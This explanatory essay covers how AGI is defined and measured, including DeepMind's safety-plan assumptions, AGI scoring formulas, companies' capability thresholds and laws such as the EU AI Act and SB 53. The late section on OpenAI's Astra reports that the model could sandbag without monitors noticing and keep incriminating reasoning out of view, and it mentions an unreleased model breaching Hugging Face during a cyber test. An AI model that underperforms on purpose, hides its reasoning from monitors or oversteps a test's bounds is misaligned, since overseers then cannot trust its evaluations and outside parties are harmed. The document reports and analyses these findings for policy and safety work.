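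Google DeepMind's researchers are "highly uncertain" when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030, so they concentrate on safeguards that developers could quickly add to current systems. They have little faith in anyone's forecasts. A review of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from non-experts'. Some news reports made the researchers' claim sound much firmer. *Google DeepMind Predicts AGI by 2030, Details Safety Plans in 145-Page Report* quotes the company as writing "We anticipate" an Exceptional AGI before the decade ends. In the paper, the matching words only explain what "short timelines" means.

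The assumption about acceleration is that recursive self-improvement might speed up progress. Shah and colleagues use a model from economics in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the amount of research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c, then effort rises with efficiency and I = c × A. The equation becomes:

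growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β. With β at 1 and λ at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 percent. With λ at 0.83, each doubling lowers it by about 11 percent. The best data come from chess programs, for which one team estimated the ratio of λ to β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields, its median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model overstates growth by leaving out experiments that need a lot of computing power, but it also understates growth by keeping the number of computers fixed. Shah and colleagues conclude only that acceleration is plausible. Economists also disagree about acceleration, and William Nordhaus has estimated that very rapid growth is a century or more away.

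The fifth assumption, approximate continuity, is that general ability won't leap ahead when computing power and research effort grow gradually. In one study, researchers predicted scores on broad collections of tests to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. Models sometimes improve suddenly on single tasks, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring more than 90 percent in one step. They can tolerate surprises that are not too large, frequent or general.

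Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be fast in calendar time. If automated researchers do a year's work in a week, a year's worth of improvement arrives in a week. Filan asked how anyone could keep up if new safeguards were due every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that AI systems would then have to do much of the safety work, and said that the difficulty of trusting such an arrangement would probably be one of the things that halted progress.

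The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, accepts most of these assumptions but calls continuity "scary as all hell". He says GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like jumps to outsiders. He also points out that ability can rise smoothly while its effects do not, because a strategy that fails at one level of skill may suddenly work at the next.

### What makes a claim robust

Google's reply to its critics implies a more general argument that people can act on a claim about AGI without first agreeing on a definition if the claim is robust, meaning that it is true under every reasonable definition. Some philosophers treat vague words in general this way, counting a sentence as true only if it is true under every sensible way of making its terms precise.

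The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to a region with vague borders, which people can be driving towards without knowing exactly where it begins. Someone driving south from Algiers, for example, can't say which kilometer of road is the first in the Sahara, but can still know that the desert is ahead and that the car should carry extra water. The arrival time is less certain, because it depends on which edge the driver has in mind, and the possible edges may be hours apart.

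The desert comparison doesn't show that AGI is near. The title of a LessWrong post, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, draws that conclusion from disagreement over the term. One reader replied that people also disagree heavily about what the second coming will look like.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term "AGI" has stopped being useful. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud". From a distance, the term pointed in a clear enough direction, but today's best systems are inside the cloud, meeting some definitions and not others. Their abilities are also uneven, so years may pass between the dates on which they meet different definitions. Toner's objection counts more against the term than against warnings about risk, because people still need to prepare for the risks even if "AGI is coming" is no longer an informative way to describe them.

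The table applies the test to four claims from the plan. It uses the definition in DeepMind's announcement, the one in the paper, and a stricter one from surveys of AI researchers that Shah and colleagues cite.

| Claim | As capable as humans at most cognitive tasks | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Better and cheaper than human workers at every task |
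|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress need not stop at the human level | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Such a system could enable severe harm | Holds, mainly through misuse and large numbers of copies | Holds | Holds |
| People would struggle to check its work without help from AI | Only partly: experts could check single answers but not millions of them | Holds for much of its work | Holds |
| Such a system is plausible by 2030 | Holds, and some people say it already exists | Holds, but is open to dispute | Much harder to defend |

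The claim about the human ceiling doesn't depend on how AGI is defined, because it doesn't mention AGI. The claim about severe harm doesn't depend on the definition either, but for a different reason. Shah and colleagues point out that only automating what people can already do, at much greater scale and speed, could produce results beyond anything people accomplish. If that is enough to cause severe harm, a more capable system could cause it too.

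The claim about 2030 is not robust. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would beat human workers at every task by 2047, which doesn't rule out 2030. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast used yet another definition, AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Its midpoint was 2040, but it still gave a 15 percent chance by 2030. Readers may disagree about whether 15 percent is "plausible", and Shah and colleagues don't give a figure.

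A claim that AGI could cause severe harm also holds under a more demanding definition of AGI, whereas a claim that AGI could exist by 2030 also holds under a less demanding one. Anyone who combines the two claims therefore has to use the same definition for both. Otherwise, a writer could take the early date that suits "most cognitive tasks", add the dangers of a system that outperforms everyone at everything, and produce a forecast that is true of neither. Shah and colleagues avoid this by using Level 4 to discuss both dates and harm.

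Robustness also depends on which definitions count as reasonable. Some people already called the chatbots of 2023 AGI, and those chatbots are at Level 1. In 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that early evidence suggested existing models did not meaningfully help anyone cause severe harm. If Level 1 counts as AGI, then "AGI could enable severe harm" was doubtful when they wrote it, and the second row of the table depends on the definition after all. Defenders of the robustness argument can exclude Level 1, but justifying that means arguing about definitions again, though only about the lowest acceptable one.

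### Preparing before the definitions settle

For most risks, Shah and colleagues favor "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. They warn that early rules can backfire, and mention that deregulating American airlines brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. But this approach doesn't work for catastrophes, because they can't be fixed after they happen. Developers have to prepare for severe harm before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would cause it, so some of their preparations will turn out to be useless or harmful. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

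Their compromise is to work now on risks from abilities they can foresee and to postpone work on more speculative risks, including new dangers from superintelligence. They expect to recognize those dangers in advance because they expect progress to be continuous. The plan therefore depends on continuous progress rather than on a strict definition of AGI.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, imagines Ford announcing that it can't rule out its faster, more capable cars deciding to run over crowds, and calling this a long-term research challenge. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants to show how strange the AI industry's position is. His story also supports the case for acting early, since few people would ask Ford to define "more capable car" before acting on the problem.

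A simple calculation shows when a definition matters to the decision. A precaution is worth its cost if

p > cost / (share of harm prevented × size of harm)

where p is the probability that the harm will occur without the precaution. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent half of a loss of 1,000 units. It is worth having if p is above 0.2 percent. People whose definitions lead them to estimates of 15 and 50 percent should both want it. Now suppose that a long halt to AI development costs 100 units and would also prevent half the loss. The threshold rises to 20 percent, and the same two people disagree. The case for preparing before definitions settle is therefore strong for cheap measures and weaker for expensive ones.

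Dragan and colleagues write that "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented". Taken literally, that would rule out building AGI at all, which they plainly do not intend. Shah and colleagues count the benefits people would lose as a drawback of caution, and observe that safety is easy to achieve if it is the only goal.

The main objection is that, without a test, people taking precautions can't know when to halt development or when their precautions are sufficient. Shah and colleagues mention that Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and ruled it out by theoretical analysis. They could settle that worry because it was about a specific physical process. The claim that AGI might cause severe harm has no comparable end point, and Shah and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold for severe harm open.

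Albanie told Filan that developers would have to stop if they could not make an adequate safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. This rule doesn't mention AGI, so it would work the same way under any definition. DeepMind also ties some of its safeguards to specific dangerous abilities. But someone still has to decide what counts as an adequate safety case, and a company racing its competitors has reasons to judge its own case leniently.

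Mowshowitz thinks a vague threshold for severe harm is acceptable in a research plan but would not work as law. This limitation matters because DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, who co-wrote the plan, said in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) that the technology "can and should be regulated". Mowshowitz also wants companies to commit in advance to who may call a halt, when they must call it and what happens next, because the pressure to continue will be greatest at that moment. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that the plan was an admirable effort but that "much more is needed", and neither he nor Mowshowitz asked for a better definition of AGI.

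### The assumptions after 2026

Progress in 2026 has strengthened the assumption that AI can exceed human abilities. In 2025 the best support for it came from board games and predicting protein shapes, but AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The assumption that the current paradigm will continue has held up too. Many people now argue about whether AGI has already arrived, so "plausible by 2030" sounds cautious. Clark reported in 2025 that Anthropic expected very powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027, and whether that forecast is coming true depends partly on which systems count. Todd found earlier in 2026 that AI clearly fell short of one demanding standard, that employers would prefer an AI for almost any job.

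The evidence on acceleration is still mixed. AI now writes much of the code at the companies that develop it, as we would expect early in a feedback loop. But AI agents did badly in Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's test of open-ended research, and the growth model above assumes that AI does all the research, including the parts that are hard to check.

The continuity assumption now looks less secure. Shah and colleagues warned that a better way of running an existing model could suddenly give its users new abilities that nobody had tested for safety. Astra's 37-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from this kind of change, in the software around the model, with no new training run to serve as a warning. The gain doesn't refute the assumption, because one benchmark doesn't measure general ability.

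The same result weakens one of Shah and colleagues' reasons for postponing work on goal drift, the possibility that a system will learn so much while working that its concepts change, and its goals with them, which could undo its safety training. They thought the danger could wait because AI was poor at learning new things on the job, and they cited an earlier version of the ARC-AGI test as a measure of that weakness. Mowshowitz already suspected in 2025 that goal drift was closer than they thought. Shah and colleagues said that developers should keep measuring this kind of learning so that they would notice when the risk became more plausible, though a high score doesn't show that Astra's goals drift.

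## The case for a single measurable definition of AGI

Google DeepMind's safety plan is designed to work without a test for AGI, but other researchers would rather write one. If AGI were defined by a list of tasks and a pass mark, people could check whether a system had passed, and they could eventually judge whether a forecast of AGI by 2030 was right.

### Replacing a loose concept with an exact one

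The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of repair explication. In 1950 he described it as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). One of his examples is "warmer". People judge warmth by touch and often disagree, so physicists use temperature instead, which anyone can read off a thermometer.

Carnap wanted a replacement to be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and simple. Temperature agrees with touch most of the time, though on a cold morning a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature. Temperature is fruitful because it appears in scientific laws, such as the one relating a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, fruitfulness is a matter of degree, and simplicity counts only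 once a candidate meets the other three requirements.

On this view, people who propose a definition of AGI have to show that it works better than the vague term, not that it is true. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls AGI a defective concept in Carnap's sense, because people need it but can't settle anything with it.

The purpose of the definition matters, though. Brun (2016) separates explication, which is meant to advance a theory, from making a word more exact for purely practical reasons. A voting age of 18 is exact enough for any election official, but people's judgment changes little on their eighteenth birthday. Like a voting age, and unlike temperature, a test for AGI could end arguments about whether AGI had arrived without helping anyone predict what AGI would do.

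### How Hendrycks and colleagues build a score

The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI*, which turns Hendrycks and colleagues' informal standard, a well-educated adult, into a set of tests drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. For more than a century, psychologists have given people batteries of tests and used factor analysis to find scores that rise and fall together. For instance, people who remember lists of digits well tend to remember lists of words well, so the theory groups the two abilities.

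The result is a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces one version with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and several related to movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than sensors or limbs. They use ten domains, each worth 10 points.

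| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
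| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a novel draft read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot the flat pattern that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| AGI score | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain divides its 10 points among narrower abilities. In reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, beliefs and planning, half marks for induction, and nothing for adaptation (the sorting-rule task in the table), so its reasoning score is 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 7. The AGI score is the sum over all ten domains, and 100 percent means AGI.

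GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but no higher on long-term memory or speed. Hendrycks and colleagues think the lack of long-term memory may be the biggest obstacle to AGI, and warn that developers can hide it. For example, a developer can put a whole codebase in the prompt each time, so that the model seems to remember a project it is rereading. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions".

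An earlier version of *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-5 at 58 percent, the figure reported in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*. The paper called a score of 100 percent unlikely within a year, but in August 2026 its website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so readers could not use it to check that prediction. An index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers later models. Scores rise from 150 for GPT-5 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, but no score on the index corresponds to AGI.

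### How the formula changes the result

Suppose a system scores 100 percent in nine domains and 0 in long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean, which is what an equally weighted sum amounts to, is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

The choice between 90 and 0 depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with adding up points, because a sum lets strong domains make up for weak ones. They say that a system with a 90 percent score and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten results along with the total.

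The geometric mean, however, is too sensitive to changes near zero. If the forgetful system improves its memory from 0 to 1 percent, its arithmetic mean rises from 90 to 90.1, while its geometric mean rises from 0 to 63.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one mean by averaging over a whole family of them:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more, when p is −1. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1. Under this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 percent, and GPT-5's falls from 58 to 24 percent.

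These figures depend partly on how the calculation handles scores of zero. GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati reports 16 percent because the calculation replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score to stop the formula from breaking down. If the replacement were 1 percent of the full score, the same scores would give a geometric mean of 39 percent.

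Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24 percent is close to the roughly 18 percent that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence because the share of puzzles solved and the share of human ability are different quantities, and two percentages can easily be close by chance.

Equal weights are also a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that they amount to a strong claim that all abilities matter equally, whereas in people some abilities are more closely tied to general intelligence than others. Reynolds offers an illustrative alternative that raises reasoning to 14 percent of the total and lowers speed to 6. With these weights, the GPT-5 profile in the table scores about 64 percent instead of 57. The alternative also cuts memory storage from 10 percent to 7, which makes the higher score awkward for Reynolds, who complains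 that equal weighting is too kind to systems that can't store memories.

Reynolds's other complaint, that a test taken once can't distinguish a lasting ability from a temporary one, is harder to answer. If a system scores 70 percent on reasoning today and 30 percent on similar problems tomorrow, it is unclear which number belongs in the total. Reynolds would retest systems after delays and under changed conditions, and measure separately whether their strengths stay the same, they retain what they have learned and they correct their mistakes.

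The choice among these formulas doesn't affect whether a system is an AGI. Under any mean that gives every domain some weight, a system's total is 100 if and only if it scores 100 percent in every domain. The choice does affect claims about how close a system is to AGI. For example, GPT-5 is more than halfway there with a simple sum but not with Fourati's measure, and no further test of GPT-5 would settle which to use.

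### Comparing systems with a sample of people

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell et al.) avoids the problem of totals by not calculating a total score. It also divides cognition into ten parts, but the parts are different. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

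Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private so that developers can't train on the answers, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative group of adults with at least a high-school education. The system's result for each faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms.

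This makes "human-level" much more definite, because it specifies the people, the tasks and the conditions. Requiring a system to beat the median person in all ten faculties is also more demanding than it may sound, because few people could do it. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. The real share is higher, since people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but it is still well below half. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their own pass mark describes someone who has mastered everything on the test, not a typical college graduate.

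The DeepMind framework is still mostly a plan. The paper's profiles describe three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google announced a public competition to fill these gaps in March 2026. The paper also doesn't specify which profile would count as AGI, so it offers a way to measure abilities but not a complete definition.

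Burnell and colleagues would test everything a developer has built around a model, rather than the model alone, since the whole system is what people use. They admit that this resembles concluding that someone has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of memory for historical events also stops measuring memory if the system can search the web. In *A Definition of AGI*, by contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues treat relying on web search as one of the contortions that hide a weakness, so the two approaches could give the same product different marks for memory.

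### Whether the tests measure what they should

A precise score is useful only if it has construct validity, meaning that it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes several ways to check it. Researchers can ask whether the tasks cover every important part of the quality, whether scores predict later performance, and whether they match scores on other tests of the same quality but not on tests of different qualities. For example, some mathematics exams ban calculators, so their questions use convenient numbers. An AI could do very well on these exams and still fail when the numbers get large.

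Many AI tests lack such checks. In a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that 78 percent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent offered any evidence of validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes a little too far in concluding that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading, because a test with no published evidence of validity may still be a good one. But a score on a test whose validity no one has checked does not justify concluding that AGI is near.

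Tests designed for people can also mislead when they are given to machines. A short test can indicate a broad ability in people because human abilities are correlated. Someone who can repeat nine digits backward probably has a good working memory in general, but a computer can store a billion digits and still be unable to follow a conversation.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested whether AI scores correlate across tests as people's scores do, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On a set of five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation among 19 models, compared with 40 to 60 percent on typical tests of people. This could reflect a very general intelligence, but it could also reflect how companies develop models. They design each model to beat the last one, train on much the same text and aim for the same benchmarks, so all the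 scores rise together.

The pattern has also changed over time. On four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024 on. The later group contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional. If they hold up, a structure that fits one generation of AI may not fit the next, let alone both machines and people.

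Hendrycks and colleagues can reasonably reply that they want to know whether a machine can do what an educated adult can, so they test it on what educated adults can do. The abilities on such a checklist don't need to be correlated. Burnell and colleagues also measure what a system achieves rather than how, though they expect that some human abilities won't matter in machines. The reply justifies the list of abilities but not the use of a handful of questions to test each one, since a machine may answer those correctly and fail on others that any person who passed would find easy.

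A benchmark also becomes less useful once the best models score above 90 percent, because their scores barely differ. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and in July 2026 The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported a score of over 90 percent. To allow for this, Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI with descriptions of tasks rather than fixed sets of questions. Graders can then use the best tests available at the time, and can rephrase questions to catch a system that has memorized the answers.

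That flexibility lets graders disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to publish their own estimates, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. But a definition is operational only if independent judges would reach the same verdict. Fixed questions would make judges agree, but would stop being useful once developers trained on them. Open descriptions would last longer but leave more room for dispute. Several teams could grade the same model independently to measure how much they disagree.

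### Why generality depends on the tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no system is general in itself. In Majumdar's notation the claim that a system A is an AGI has the form

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where T is a set of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the scoring rule and B is the budget of computing power, time and other resources. Majumdar proves that one system can be an AGI under one choice of μ and not under another. The proof takes a task that the system does well and a task that it does badly. If the exam consists only of the first, the system passes, and if it consists only of the second, the system fails.

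Less extreme changes can also reverse the verdict. Suppose a system must succeed on 95 percent of tasks to pass, and it can do everything in the exam but not some task outside it. If an examiner adds that task and makes it 6 percent of the exam, the system fails. The proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the exam allows, which is 5 percent here, although Majumdar describes such changes as arbitrarily small.

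GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar interactive environments, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that GPT-5.6 scored about 20 times higher, which is still below 10 percent. Yet GPT-5.6 scored over 90 percent on both earlier versions of the test. Judged by ARC-AGI-2, it would have seemed close to general, even though its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested it had barely begun. Astra has since done far better on ARC-AGI-3 too.

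Majumdar concludes that forecasts of AGI are category errors unless they specify the tasks and the scoring. This is a fair criticism of most forecasts, but it supports the case for a measurable definition. The forecast "An AI will score 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' test by 2030" specifies the tasks, at least roughly. The theorem implies that no test, however good, can reveal a generality that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. For example, metacognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties but not one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, so a system could score 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' test and still fall below the human median in metacognition.

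### What a high score implies about danger

Hendrycks and colleagues do not present their score as a measure of danger. They name several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. Pandemic AI could create a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and Cyberwarfare AI could carry out complex attacks on power grids or banks. Self-Sustaining AI could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself. Recursive AI could develop better AI entirely without people. A system that scores far below 100 percent might be one of these, because the general knowledge domain covers what most educated people know and gives no points for expertise in virology.

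Equal point gains can also carry different risks. GPT-5 lost 4 of the 10 points available for auditory processing, and a later model could recover them by distinguishing the sounds in words, keeping a beat, judging melodies and speaking more naturally. It could also gain 4 points by learning to form new associations and retain them. The memory improvement matters much more to anyone worried about goal drift, or about a system that pursues a plan for weeks. Readers would need the ten separate results to tell which improvement had taken place, because both would raise the total by the same amount.

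Both approaches also measure what a system can do, not what it tends to do. Burnell and colleagues call a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, its propensities, and leave them for separate study. Two systems with identical profiles could behave very differently if only one deceived its operators. Burnell and colleagues add that cognitive tests do not replace testing a system in the work it will do.

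The score could still prove fruitful in Carnap's sense. Researchers could score a few dozen models, test the same models for skill at cyberattacks or biological weapons work, and see whether the AGI score predicts the results better than a simpler measure, such as the computing power used in training. Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores for two models, which is too few for this test.

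## The case for replacing AGI with specific capability thresholds

Since an AGI score doesn't measure danger, some people think testers should look directly for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or making pathogens, without deciding whether a system is generally intelligent. Testers would check whether the system has passed a capability threshold, a stated level of a specific ability at which extra safeguards become necessary.

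Many developers already use specific capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published safety policies, and treats capability thresholds as a common element. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions AGI in its first sentence, as part of the company's mission, but ties its safeguards to three narrower areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

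### From a threat to a safeguard

Developers begin with a threat model, an account of how people, or the AI system itself, could use one of the system's abilities to cause severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The company puts an area on its main list only if the threat is plausible, measurable and severe, if people couldn't carry it out without frontier AI, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. One such threat is that someone with basic scientific training makes a known biological weapon with an AI's help.

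Next they work out what a model would have to be able to do for that to happen. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes this as finding the main paths to severe harm and then the minimum abilities a model needs to follow one. OpenAI sets the threshold for the amateur weapon-maker at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021.

Developers can't test whether a model would help amateurs build weapons by asking amateurs to build them, so they need a substitute. OpenAI thinks a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main things that stops amateurs, and therefore tests whether models can spot mistakes in laboratory work. On one set of virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22 percent. OpenAI set its warning level at 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 56 percent, according to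 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A model's test results determine which safeguards it needs. OpenAI requires adequate protections before release for a model at its lower level, High, and also during development for one at its upper level, Critical. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its actual thresholds, because a model might otherwise cross one between two rounds of testing.

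This chain makes disagreements easier to locate, and critics can state them without defining AGI. One critic might think that amateurs fail because they can't get the materials, in which case the virology questions measure the wrong thing. Another might accept the test but doubt that the safeguards work.

### Thresholds for cyberattacks

Both companies have cybersecurity thresholds. In the table, a "hardened" system is one with strong defenses, and "uplift" is the extra help an attacker gets compared with having no generative AI.

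| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company then requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Safeguards against misuse before release, and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal | Safeguards during development, and a halt until the company has specified them |
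| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Protection against theft of the model, and a safety case before external release |

OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do, which testers can check on a computer. Google DeepMind's describes a result, which also depends on how many attackers would use the model and how fast defenders repair their systems. If software companies became much better at fixing flaws, the same model could fall below Google DeepMind's threshold while remaining above OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what people worry about, but OpenAI's is easier to test.

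The companies also apply their rules at different times. Google DeepMind requires its review of misuse safeguards only before external release. It covers risky internal use separately, under rules for models that might evade oversight or speed up AI research. A rule that applies only at release comes too late to prevent harm during testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounts how an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test in 2026.

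### Rewriting a question about AGI

A legislator who hears Brockman's remark about "the AGI era" might ask whether Astra is an AGI and therefore dangerous. If the legislator avoids the word "AGI", as Chalmers would suggest, they can instead ask three questions based on OpenAI's thresholds, and the system card contains the company's answers.

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Can Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with nobody guiding it? | Yes, so it is at the Critical level |
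| Can it help an amateur make a known biological weapon, or an expert make a dangerous new one? | Possibly the former, so OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution; not the latter |
| Does it help AI research as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024? | No, so it is below High |

The answer about cybersecurity had practical effects that Brockman's remark did not. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI had already suspended some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and it did not restart its largest training run until August 28. It released Astra on September 3 but limited the most advanced cybersecurity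 uses to a small group of testers.

Thresholds also let people compare a company's expectations with what happened. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold for cybersecurity risk. Scores on one type of hacking exercise had risen from 27 to 76 percent in about three months. In February 2026, the company released the first model that it treated as High. OpenAI itself decided that the threshold had been reached, so this is a weaker check than an outside verdict.

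The legislator loses some information in the rewriting. The three answers don't cover how many jobs Astra could do, so they are little help to someone worried about unemployment. They also don't show whether a forecast of AGI by 2030 has come true.

They also leave out how Astra tends to behave. OpenAI found that Astra respected security restrictions better than its predecessor did but would be harder to monitor. Astra has more control over the reasoning it writes down before answering, and it includes incriminating information there less often. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can do this, not how often it would do so uninstructed. But an AI that can hide its abilities could deliberately underperform on a test of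 dangerous capabilities, which would make all three answers unreliable.

### Laws that avoid the term

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is general-purpose if it displays "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. It poses systemic risk if its "high-impact capabilities" could cause widespread damage to public health, safety, rights or society. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

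The Act also has a fixed number. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computational operations. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable values and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the line. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026.

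California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The law's text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes some exclusions, including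 risks from information that is already public.

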